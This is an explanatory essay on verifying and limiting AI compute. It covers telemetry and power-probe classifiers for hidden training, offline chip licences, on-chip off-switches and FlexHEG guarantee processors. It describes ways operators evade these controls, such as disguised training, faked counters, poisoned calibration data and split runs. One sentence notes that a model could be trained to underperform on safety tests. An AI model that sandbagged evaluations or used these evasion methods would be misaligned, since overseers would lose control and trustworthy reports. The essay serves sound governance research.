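Training is harder to recognise than Ethereum mining because developers can rearrange it in many ways and still get a useful model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists as an open question whether anyone could reliably classify jobs as training, inference or work unrelated to AI.

Cloud companies already collect much of the evidence a classifier would use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, list billing records, power consumption, traffic between machines, and how heavily a job uses each chip's cores and memory. They expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, and the chips to communicate with each other in regular patterns but send little traffic to the internet. Providers normally cannot inspect the customer's code and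 data, which would be the best evidence of the job's purpose.

The 95% accuracy that policy papers often cite for this kind of classifier measures how well it could tell which AI model a job was training. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used 3,430 labelled jobs from a supercomputer at MIT, described in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). All of these were AI training jobs, covering ten families of model. The classifier used seven GPU readings, including temperature, memory use and power. The result shows that different models leave recognisable traces. Ansari describes it as accuracy "in identifying AI training across ten different model architectures", but the classifier never had to distinguish training from inference or from a weather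 simulation.

Ansari also wrote, in April 2026, that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise. Within months, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did so in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine built-in readings once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Over five rounds covering 20 families of disguise, they alternated between inventing ways to disguise training and retraining their classifier to catch them.

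The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Once it had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Its performance on unfamiliar disguises matters more, because an evader can wait to see what the regulator uses and then design around it. When Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, the retrained version caught between 43% and 87% of the ones it had not learned from.

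Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics favours whoever is trying to detect training. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as inference on it. But a power reading does not measure how much text the chip has processed, so an operator willing to train more slowly can match the power use of a chip that only runs inference. The extra energy makes hiding training harder but not impossible, though they think the burden would be prohibitive for a frontier model.

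All these results assume that the readings are genuine. The operator's software reads the counters, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that this software could invent values or replay a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say that a real system would need protected counters, signed readings and secure boot for the monitoring software.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the counters by clamping a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, a classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Ansari had objected that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. That may be true of a building's electricity meter, but the probe took ten million readings a second.

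The classifier also caught at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises they tried, without having been trained on the disguise being tested. The fourth disguise used fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the weights, and the classifier caught it between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. These are good results for one GPU in a laboratory. Using the probe would require an inspector with access to the hardware, and probably continuous monitoring on site.

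### False alarms in a large fleet

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if forbidden jobs are rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 jobs a month, of which 100 are forbidden training runs. Suppose also that the classifier gives one verdict per job and is right 95% of the time for both forbidden and permitted jobs. It flags 95 of the forbidden runs. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 permitted jobs, which is 4,995. The chance that a flagged job is really forbidden is:

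95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

Investigators would open more than 50 cases for each violation they found. The second row of the table replaces the 95% with the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured on their recordings, where the classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. The third row uses 95% again but assumes that the company checks only its 1,000 largest jobs, and that these include all 100 forbidden runs.

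| Assumptions | Forbidden runs flagged | Permitted jobs flagged | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% accuracy, all jobs | 95 of 100 | 4,995 of 99,900 | 1.9% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's rates, all jobs | 99 of 100 | 3,057 of 99,900 | 3.1% |
| 95% accuracy, largest 1,000 jobs | 95 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 68% |

Reducing the number of jobs to check helps far more here than using the better classifier. Heim and colleagues warn that "even a 5% error rate may be prohibitively high" and recommend filtering jobs by size, since a provider can ignore the vast majority of its jobs if the rule concerns only very large ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise confines its proposals to uses of thousands of chips for several months. The obvious way to evade such a filter is to split a large run into pieces that each look small, as people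 split bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit.

The best reply to the semantic gap is to write rules about large-scale training rather than intent. Unlike intent, large-scale training has features that show up in the hardware, such as the number of chips, the traffic between them and the phases of a training step, so a classifier has something to measure. Baker and colleagues caution that somebody still has to show that a limit on computation addresses the original worry.

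### Asking the operator first

Cooperative operators can also say what they are running. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider check the customer's identity, collect a declaration of the job, test the declaration with a classifier, and investigate if the result is inconclusive. A false alarm might then lead to an email or a phone call rather than a report to a regulator.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this for operators the inspector does not trust. Kimpson recorded the current an H200 drew during permitted work, which was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson then built a detector from these recordings alone. It flagged anything that differed from them, so it needed no examples of forbidden training or of disguises. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training,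 including training under five kinds of disguise. When Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among declared inference, the detector caught them all, with a median delay of three seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held across 10,000 GPUs, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and GPUs working on the same job might set off alarms together. Still, a large data centre would clearly need a much lower rate or some way of combining alarms. Kimpson also used only one small model, and did not test the detector against an operator who adjusts a disguise to evade it.

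The recordings of permitted work are a weakness because someone has to make them on the operator's own hardware. Kimpson found that mixing 18 windows of training into the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one disguise from 100% to zero. The detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would have seen no sign of a problem. Testing the detector with undisguised training would not have revealed the problem either, because it still flagged more than 99% of that training.

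If its recordings of the electrical current are reliable, a probe can confirm that a company that declared fine-tuning is doing fine-tuning. But the current may look much the same whether the model is being trained on papers about fertiliser or nerve agents. To catch a lie about the papers, an inspector would have to look at them or re-run the declared job on a trusted machine.

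## Compute licences and off-switches inside the chip

CNAS and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, both proposed offline licensing in January 2024. An offline licence is a signed permission for a set amount of computation, which a chip can check without a network connection. Once the chip has done that much computation, it shuts down or slows down until its owner supplies another licence. The limit applies to every job, so the chip does not have to identify what any job is for.

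O'Gara and colleagues point to a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy a licence before they can use certain processor functions. But a regulator should expect much more determined attacks than Intel faces, because a state that got around the regulator's licence might gain a military advantage, whereas a customer who got around Intel's would cost the company some revenue.

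### A licence in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, April 2024) describes a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, possibly within a year. Petrie thought the change would probably be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, because the chip would not need to distinguish between kinds of jobs.

The design relies on digital signatures. The regulator signs each licence with a private key that it keeps secret. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance. In Petrie's example the allowance is 10^15 clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's internal clock. If the clock ticks 1.5 billion times a second, the allowance lasts about 7.7 days.

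The chip then works through these steps:

1. Secure boot checks that the firmware carries the chipmaker's signature.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any the chip has already used, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
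4. If a licence passes, the firmware records its number as used and adds its cycles to the allowance.
5. The chip works normally while the allowance counts down. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

The chip's identity number stops an owner from sharing one licence among multiple chips, and the rising licence numbers stop them from using the same licence twice.

The weak point is the firmware. Petrie's design stores the regulator's public key there, where the chipmaker's signature protects the key from alteration. Anyone who can get firmware signed by the chipmaker can therefore replace the regulator's key or leave out the licence check. Petrie warns about stolen signing keys and insiders at the chipmaker. A chipmaker could also sign firmware that lacks the check by accident, much as Nvidia signed its faulty mining driver.

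Older firmware is a problem too, because it has a genuine signature but no licence check. Petrie proposes rollback protection, a counter in the chip that can only go up and records the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. This works once the owner has installed the new version and raised the counter. But if a release has a flaw, the owner can keep using it by never updating. A regulator could demand a signed report of the firmware version before issuing more licences, but if the flaw disables the licence check, the owner would no longer need them.

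The chip also needs somewhere safe to record which licences it has used. Petrie suggests fuses, which a chip can burn but not restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If 100 are free and each licence burns one, licences of 7.7 days would use them all up in a little over two years. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. Restarts use up fuses faster, because in Petrie's basic design a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off and has to start a new licence. Longer licences save fuses, but a regulator who wants to stop the chips then has to wait longer.

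### What the meter measures

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. However, the clock keeps running while the chip waits for data, and an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so two owners with identical licences could do very different amounts of computation. This hardly matters for Petrie's purpose, which was to enable or disable whole chips under export controls, but it makes clock cycles a rough way to enforce a limit in FLOP.

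O'Gara and colleagues list other things to count: uses of the arithmetic units, traffic to memory, traffic between chips, and energy. Counting traffic between chips, for example, would reveal more about training spread over a large cluster than a clock does. Rohlf notes that engineers could repurpose the debugging counters already in GPUs for licensing, but chipmakers designed those counters for owners who want accurate numbers.

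Petrie would therefore compare several readings and have the chip discard the rest of its allowance if they disagreed. An attacker would then have to falsify several meters consistently, which is harder than falsifying one. But an honest owner with a faulty meter would also lose the allowance, so the chipmaker has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. An attacker can then try to stay within that margin.

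### Thousands of small switches

Firmware licensing checks the licence in one place, so one successful attack unlocks the whole chip. Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of security blocks, each of which checks the licence independently and controls a small part of the chip.

A block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. It generates a nonce, a random number used only once, which the owner sends to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit and raises its allowance if the signature is valid. The allowance falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as sending packets of data left or right according to the first digit of their address. The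 packets then don't reach their destination, and the calculation fails.

A compute licence works as a dead man's switch, like the pedal a train driver has to keep pressing. An authoriser can turn off a chip by withholding permission, even if the chip is in a shielded building at an unknown address, where an "off" signal could not reliably reach it.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits around them, whereas in computer security one successful attack is usually enough. The main attacker Petrie has in mind is a secret, billion-dollar private project trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and resisting a state is a more ambitious goal.

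All this takes up surprisingly little of the chip. Petrie estimates fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, nearly all of them for checking signatures. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the calculation is:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million

400 million / 80 billion = 0.5%

That figure is the blocks' share of the chip's transistors, and also of its area if the blocks are packed as densely as everything else. It leaves out extra wiring and design time, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

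The communication is a bigger burden than it first looks. By the paper's estimate, each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. At 16 bytes per nonce, that is enough for several hundred blocks, but 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. At 160 kilobytes per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out 16 gigabytes each time it renewed its licences. An ordinary data centre could manage that easily, but some AI developers want to cut their most sensitive clusters off from outside networks. Random numbers look the same as encrypted secrets, so someone checking the outgoing data would find it hard to rule out that it contained pieces of a model.

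Petrie's calculation of how often nonces might repeat assumes a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks that need two licences a day. The authoriser would therefore have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. At that rate, its private key would be in constant use on a system that takes requests from outside, though no named critic seems to have raised this. Unlike the blocks, the signing system depends on updatable software, and a thief who obtained the key could license every chip with the matching public key. Petrie's precautions include hardened modules for storing keys, different keys for different batches of chips, and a requirement that several parties cooperate to sign, though who those parties should be is a separate political dispute.

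Redundancy also adds parts that can fail. A cluster of 100,000 chips would contain a billion blocks. If one block in a billion failed each day and stopped its chip, the cluster would lose a chip a day, perhaps in the middle of a training run. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms can cause real trouble in clusters of thousands of chips. Petrie replies that engineers could use the same techniques that already keep a chip's other blocks reliable. This is a fair reply for manufacturing defects, but these blocks, unlike the others, also stop working when a message fails to arrive.

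### Replacing a broken signature scheme

A chipmaker could change the signature scheme in Petrie's firmware design with another update, but not the one in the security blocks, because their public keys and checking circuits are part of the silicon. Their main scheme is the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which is compact and widely used. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public one. Anyone who did this could issue licences for every chip with that key, without physical access to the chips.

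In December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised the owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports that new purchases for those systems must use such cryptography from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order has moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. ECDSA is not on the list of approved algorithms that Stern (2026) presented in March.

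None of this means that anyone has broken ECDSA. The officials said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts found no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, though they too recommended moving quickly. The rules also cover government systems, not commercial AI chips. But new chip features may take six to eight years to come into wide use. If work on the off-switch began now, chips that relied on ECDSA alone would become common between 2032 and 2034, after the US government is due to have replaced ECDSA.

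The NSA's warnings do not all apply equally to licences. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they may be able to read once they have better tools. That is a serious problem for secrets, but a licence contains none, and its signature needs to resist forgery only while the chip is in use. The agency also warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, and this applies directly to a security block that can check only ECDSA signatures.

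Engineers could wire in a post-quantum scheme instead, but they would have to choose one for the chip's whole working life. The general-purpose signature scheme on Stern's list is ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Stern anticipated no major revisions to the list, but at the end of November Anthropic published research that weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Otto reports that the company found no practical break but was "somewhat less confident in the math" over the long run. For signing firmware, the list recommends two other schemes, LMS and XMSS, which rely on hash functions instead of lattices. A post-quantum circuit might also be larger. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of an H100, and chipmakers would be much less willing to give up the space.

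Petrie anticipated much of this problem and proposed mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use post-quantum signatures. Others would share a secret key with the authoriser and use AES-256, a standard cipher on the NSA's list. The rest would use no cryptography. Each would store 10,000 secret random bits that the authoriser also has, and a licence would consist of the 50 bits the block requested.

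That last group slowly uses up its secret. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 of the 10,000 bits. A forger who had kept all the old licences would know about half of any new request and have to guess the other 25 bits. Trying all 2^25 possibilities, or about 34 million, would take about a year if the block accepted only one guess a second. This is weak by the standards of modern cryptography, but it would not get weaker if someone broke both ECDSA and ML-DSA.

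The mixture is a good answer because a forger who broke one scheme would still face the blocks that used the others. The authoriser could keep licensing the broken blocks while relying on the rest. This works only if each kind of block controls enough of the chip that it alone can make the chip useless. An attacker may also try to extract the shared secrets that some blocks hold, a risk that the ECDSA design avoided.

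### From the threat to the mechanism

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the RAND report that proposed licensing, published a critique of hardware-enabled mechanisms later in 2024. Heim recommended starting with a threat, working out what assurance would counter it, and only then choosing a mechanism. Heim also asked what hardware would add to what software can already do, and accepted that no mechanism can separate good AI from bad.

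Licensing does well on this test when the threat is smuggling. Suppose a dealer resells 500 GPUs to a buyer in a country under export controls, and the exporting government wants assurance that they will be of little use there. With licensing, the chips stop working within days or weeks unless someone lies to the regulator to get more licences. Software at a cloud company would not help, because the buyer runs the chips privately.

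Licensing adds much less when a customer rents GPUs from a cooperative cloud company. The company can already close the customer's account, so a licence in the chip would do the same job at greater expense. The licence becomes useful if the regulator doubts the cloud company will act, or if someone might steal the chips.

A licence gives no assurance about the contents of the chemistry papers that the company uses to fine-tune its model. Petrie would let regulators ask applicants what they want the chips for, which may well help. But the assurance would come from investigating the applicant, and the chip would only enforce the regulator's decision.

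### A licence for 10^26 FLOP

Regulators have used the amount of computation as a stand-in for danger when they cannot measure danger directly. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The main argument for such thresholds is that more computation has produced more capable models. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues calculated in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the computation used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, or about 4.5 times a year.

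Rohlf accepts that models trained with more computation do better on standard tests, but doubts that this makes them more dangerous. Rohlf complained in April 2024 that people mostly assumed the danger and almost never supported it with data. O'Gara and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding later that year that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This partly answers the complaint, but o1 was notable for reasoning at length before it answered, which takes computation after training has finished. The finding is therefore a poor argument for counting only the computation used in training.

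To see what a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would mean for a licensing scheme, suppose each chip manages 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second during training, which is about 40% of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so:

4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day

10^26 / (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 29 days. If each licence lasted 7.7 days, the cluster would need about 375,000 licences, or roughly four per chip.

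But those licences contain no information about which model the chips are training. The owner could use all 375,000 on one model at the threshold, or on a thousand models that each use a thousandth as much compute. To ensure that no model passes 10^26 FLOP, a regulator would have to give the owner fewer licences in total, or use other evidence to work out which chips were working together. This objection follows from the design, but no named critic seems to have made it.

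The table compares that training run with three others, using the same assumptions about the chips.

| Training run | FLOP | Chip-days | Licences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run at the threshold | 10^26 | 2.9 million | 375,000 |
| An equally capable model three years later, if the computation needed halves each year | 1.25 × 10^25 | 362,000 | 47,000 |
| One site's share, if four sites divide the original run equally | 2.5 × 10^25 | 723,000 | 94,000 |
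| Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10,000 papers | 4.2 × 10^19 | 1.2 | 1 |

Better algorithms make a fixed threshold outdated. The yearly halving in the second row is only an assumption, but at that rate, training an equally capable model would take less than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, after about three years and four months. Meanwhile, O'Gara and colleagues report that the largest training runs have been growing by more than four times a year. At that pace, a developer would go from 10^26 FLOP to more than 6 × 10^27 in three years. Over time, the threshold would cover more of the largest runs but also miss more models with the capabilities that first worried people. A regulator could keep lowering it, but would then have to license many more ordinary projects.

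Fine-tuning is a bigger problem because it starts from a model that someone has already paid to train. The last row is based on papers of 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) each. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the total is 6 × 70 billion × 100 million operations. Eight chips could do this in less than four hours. The total is less than a millionth of the threshold, and a single licence would cover it six times over. If those papers were about nerve agents, the fine-tuning might add more danger than the last million chip-days of the original training.

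O'Gara and colleagues think that spreading the training over several sites would mostly hurt attempts to limit or verify the size of a cluster. Licensing would suffer less, because every chip still needs its own licence wherever it is, but the licences would be harder to add up. If four companies in four countries each did a quarter of the run, each national regulator would record 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the threshold. To count the whole run, the regulators would have to share their records and realise that the four companies were training the same model.

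### Buying time

Supporters of licensing can concede all of this and still make a good argument that limiting computation can give people time to respond, without anyone measuring whether a model is safe. Petrie points out that if someone discovered dangerous capabilities in a frontier model, regulators could delay new licences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives the example of a laboratory finding that a typical way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. The chips would play no part in that discovery, but they would help keep other developers from repeating the work while people decided what to do.

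The speed of a stop would depend on the licences already issued. If an owner had just started a 7.7-day licence and had another in reserve, the chip could run for about 15 more days. Petrie worries about owners stockpiling licences, and suggests making them prove they have used their old ones before they get more. The security blocks make stockpiling harder, since nobody can sign a licence for a random number that the block has not yet generated. Very short licences would allow a faster stop, but a broken network connection could then shut down a law-abiding data centre, so Petrie recommends licences that last for days.

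Withholding licences from every chip would also prevent fine-tuning, because a chip without a licence cannot run even a four-hour job. But it would also stop hospitals from reading scans on the same kind of chip. A government would be reluctant to do that except in an extreme emergency, and would probably prefer to withhold licences only from the largest clusters, so small fine-tuning jobs could continue.

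Algorithms could still improve during a pause. If the computation needed for a given capability kept halving each year, it would fall by about 29% during a six-month pause. The fall might be smaller, since researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A pause would also not affect the many chips already sold without licensing, unless their owners installed new firmware.

These are reasons to expect a shorter or less complete delay, but even an incomplete delay could be valuable if people had urgent safety research or negotiations to finish. The regulator would still need to decide in advance what kind of discovery would justify withholding licences and who would look for it, because the clock cycles reported by the chips would look the same after such a discovery as before it.

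## A second processor that checks every job: the FlexHEG design

A compute licence limits how much work a chip does but does not connect that work to any particular model. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are an attempt to make that connection with a second, smaller processor beside each AI chip, which would check the chip's jobs against rules that people could change later. The idea comes from David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which commissioned three reports on it, dated April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering.

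### Two processors in one box

The smaller chip is the guarantee processor. In the most robust version, it sits on the data path, so everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through it or through a buffer it can read. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock. The guarantee processor can encrypt outgoing data, sign statements about what the AI chip has done, and block a job.

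A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors. If its sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it or by igniting nanothermite, a material that gives off intense heat.

The guarantee processor's design and code would be open, so rival governments could read them and compare the published design with scans of chips picked at random. This is more practical than opening up an AI chip, because the guarantee processor can be small and simple and need not contain the chipmaker's trade secrets. Openness suits the enclosure less well. Attackers tend to have the advantage over physical defences, so hardware-security engineers often rely on keeping their designs secret, which a fully open enclosure would rule out. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the top US government rating for physical protection,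 sold by IBM and Private Machines, and neither company publishes much about how its protection works.

### A training job with a FLOP limit

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 of these devices, under a rule that no model may use more than 10^26 FLOP. Combining the protocols that Petrie and Aarne sketch, the job would go roughly like this:

1. The developer declares which devices will exchange data. Their guarantee processors look up one another's public keys and set up encrypted links, so an undeclared device cannot read the traffic.
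2. Each AI chip restarts to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor sets a FLOP counter to zero.
3. During training, the developer's software declares each operation, such as multiplying one block of numbers by another. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares the answers.
4. When a chip sends results to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log of the FLOP done by every chip that contributed to them.
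5. The guarantee processors also record a hash of any data that comes from outside the cluster.
6. If the finished model is within the limit, a guarantee processor signs a claim that this model used fewer than 10^26 FLOP. The exact total and the details of the training stay private.

If the devices are configured only to verify claims, the developer can keep training past the limit of 10^26 FLOP but cannot get the signed claim. If they are configured to enforce rules as well, the guarantee processor blocks the operation that would take the model past the limit.

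The random checks need little computing power. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor that can repeat the work of one of the 192 arithmetic units on Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. If it checked one operation in 192 and the developer falsified 100 operations, it would have about a 41% chance of catching at least one. With 1,000 false operations, the chance would be 99.5%. This assumes the developer cannot predict which operations the processor will check.

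The log has to list each chip separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. If the log kept only a running total, chip A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

A full record of the operations is much harder to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip might generate 10 kilobytes of declarations a second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would generate a gigabyte a second. No single guarantee processor could store that for long. Most rules about anything more complicated than FLOP would need the processors to share the analysis, and nobody has worked out how to do this for every kind of rule.

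A developer might also stop at the limit, save the model, and load it into a "new" job as outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the devices accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has vouched for it or if its hash is at least three months old. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would then take ten runs and more than two years of waiting. An honest developer with new data would also have to wait or pay for an audit.

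For the company fine-tuning its model on chemistry papers, the log would contain a hash of the papers. An auditor who later received the papers could use the hash to confirm that they were the ones the company had used, which a power probe cannot do. Somebody would still have to read them to find out whether they concerned nerve agents. Petrie and colleagues accept this limit. They give the example of a search for security flaws in a computer system, where the device cannot determine whether the owner means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

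They also suggest that devices could require safety tests during a model's training and stop the training if the model failed. The hardware could confirm that the tests ran on the right model. But a developer might have trained the model to underperform on such tests, and Petrie and colleagues say that preventing this is "a very difficult open problem".

### What the owner can rely on

In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad defines the design by the guarantees it must provide, several of which protect the chip's owner. These guarantees follow the three standard goals of information security. The table compares them with what would be possible on a controller that served only a regulator.

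| Goal | What it means | Davidad's requirement | Controller serving only a regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality | Nobody else can read your data | The device must never help anyone to read it covertly, whatever firmware it receives later | Could copy data to the regulator in secret |
| Integrity | Nobody else can alter your data | The device must never help anyone to alter it | Could change a job or its results |
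| Availability | Nobody can erase your data or stop your computations | The authority may block computations, but only under policies it has disclosed | Could stop any job without giving a reason |

A government that wanted to slow down one company that had annoyed it could use the regulator's controller to do so secretly, and let the company blame faulty equipment. A FlexHEG would require a disclosed policy, so the company would at least know what was happening and could go to court.

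Davidad also wants the device to work when the owner has cut it off from the outside world. Rules could arrive through a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. The device could even check its location this way if it received signed signals from satellites. Receiving data only one way protects the owner's secrets and avoids giving a dangerous AI system a way to send data out.

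In return, the design is meant to guarantee the authority that its limits on what the chip may run will hold even if a foreign government covertly helps the owner, and that anyone who breaks the device open will be left with a useless chip.

### Rules in updatable firmware

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so anyone who can change the firmware can change the rules. A FlexHEG would require several parties to sign firmware updates, for instance any five of eight governments, rather than the manufacturer alone. Nvidia released its faulty mining driver by itself, but five governments would have to approve a similar mistake in a FlexHEG. However, any four of the eight governments could also block an urgent repair by refusing to sign it.

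Owners might not install a stricter rule. Petrie and Aarne would solve this with expiring licences, each of which requires a minimum firmware version. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for no longer than that. Davidad suggests updating policies as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency.

This flexibility undermines the promise of confidentiality. If the signatories can install any rule, they can install one that makes the chip report on its owner. Davidad wants each device to permanently limit what future updates can do. But Petrie and colleagues, who include Davidad, concluded that this is "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions. Engineers would need a precise definition of something like a backdoor, and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever update, so any mistake in it would be permanent.

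The report's fallback is to use the devices only for verification and never force an update. Owners could then refuse rules they considered abusive, but an owner with something to hide could refuse rules too. An outsider would learn from the signed claims which version of the rules the owner was using, and would have to decide how to respond.

Davidad is more confident about preventing ordinary bugs. A US military research project called HACMS, which ran in the 2010s, showed that people can write software with no exploitable flaws, and Davidad expects AI to make the necessary proofs much less work. Davidad is less certain about protecting the hardware against physical attack, but thinks it is possible.

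### Between the AI chip and its data

A guarantee processor can check only the data that reaches it. The easiest place to add one is a spare slot in the server, but that is off the data path, and an attacker could more easily feed the processor false readings there. It could try to read the AI chip's memory directly, but those readings might pass through other components that a sophisticated attacker controls, and Nvidia's confidential computing currently blocks outside devices from reading that memory.

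Petrie and Aarne therefore favour the network interface card, which connects servers to the rest of the cluster. Operators can already replace this card, and Amazon has long used its own version as a security boundary. But much of the traffic never reaches it. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 GPUs in a rack exchange data through separate, faster links called NVLink. The eight chips that could do the fine-tuning job might sit in one such rack and communicate only over NVLink, so the guarantee processor would again depend on reading their memory.

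Baker and colleagues see the same trade-off. A monitor on each chip's own connections would miss much less, but someone would have to modify very fast, proprietary links, or memory that comes in the same package as the chip. They expect this to be very difficult.

Passing all the traffic through another component also takes computing power. Ansari called the cost an open question that the published literature had not addressed. Petrie and Aarne had in fact made a rough estimate for encryption. They assumed about 75 operations for each byte and compared the total with the 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations that an H100 can do in a second. For NVLink, which carries up to 900 billion bytes a second, this gives:

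(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4%

| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between the GPU and its memory | 3 trillion | 11% |
| Between neighbouring GPUs (NVLink) | 900 billion | 3% |
| Towards the wider network (PCIe) | 128 billion | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2%, rising to 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if political leaders strongly supported the scheme. Computing power is only a rough guide to cost, and dedicated circuits could encrypt more cheaply. Still, encrypting traffic to the network looks affordable, while encrypting all traffic to memory would be hard to justify without strong political support. Ansari's question remains partly open because the estimate covers only encryption, not delays or the work of checking what the data is for. An interlock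 would also need replacing as links got faster.

### Cooling and repair

The enclosure around a chip such as Nvidia's B200 has to release up to 1,200 watts of heat. In the interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) calculated that if heat had to escape through two centimetres of solid copper, a 700-watt chip would run 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. This is tolerable, but it uses up a good part of the usual cooling margin. The alternatives are to blow air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, or to run liquid-cooling pipes through the wall. Both require openings that the sensors have to protect.

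Repairs may be the bigger problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. Technicians normally open the server and replace the broken part. With a sealed enclosure, they would have to break the seal and have someone trusted replace the part, or leave the broken chip in place.

Larger enclosures are easier to design, since they can follow the standard dimensions of a rack, but they need opening more often. Suppose each GPU has a 5% chance of needing repair in a given year. An enclosure with one GPU has the same 5% chance of needing to be opened, but for one with 72 GPUs, the chance that at least one will need repair is:

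1 − 0.95^72 ≈ 97.5%

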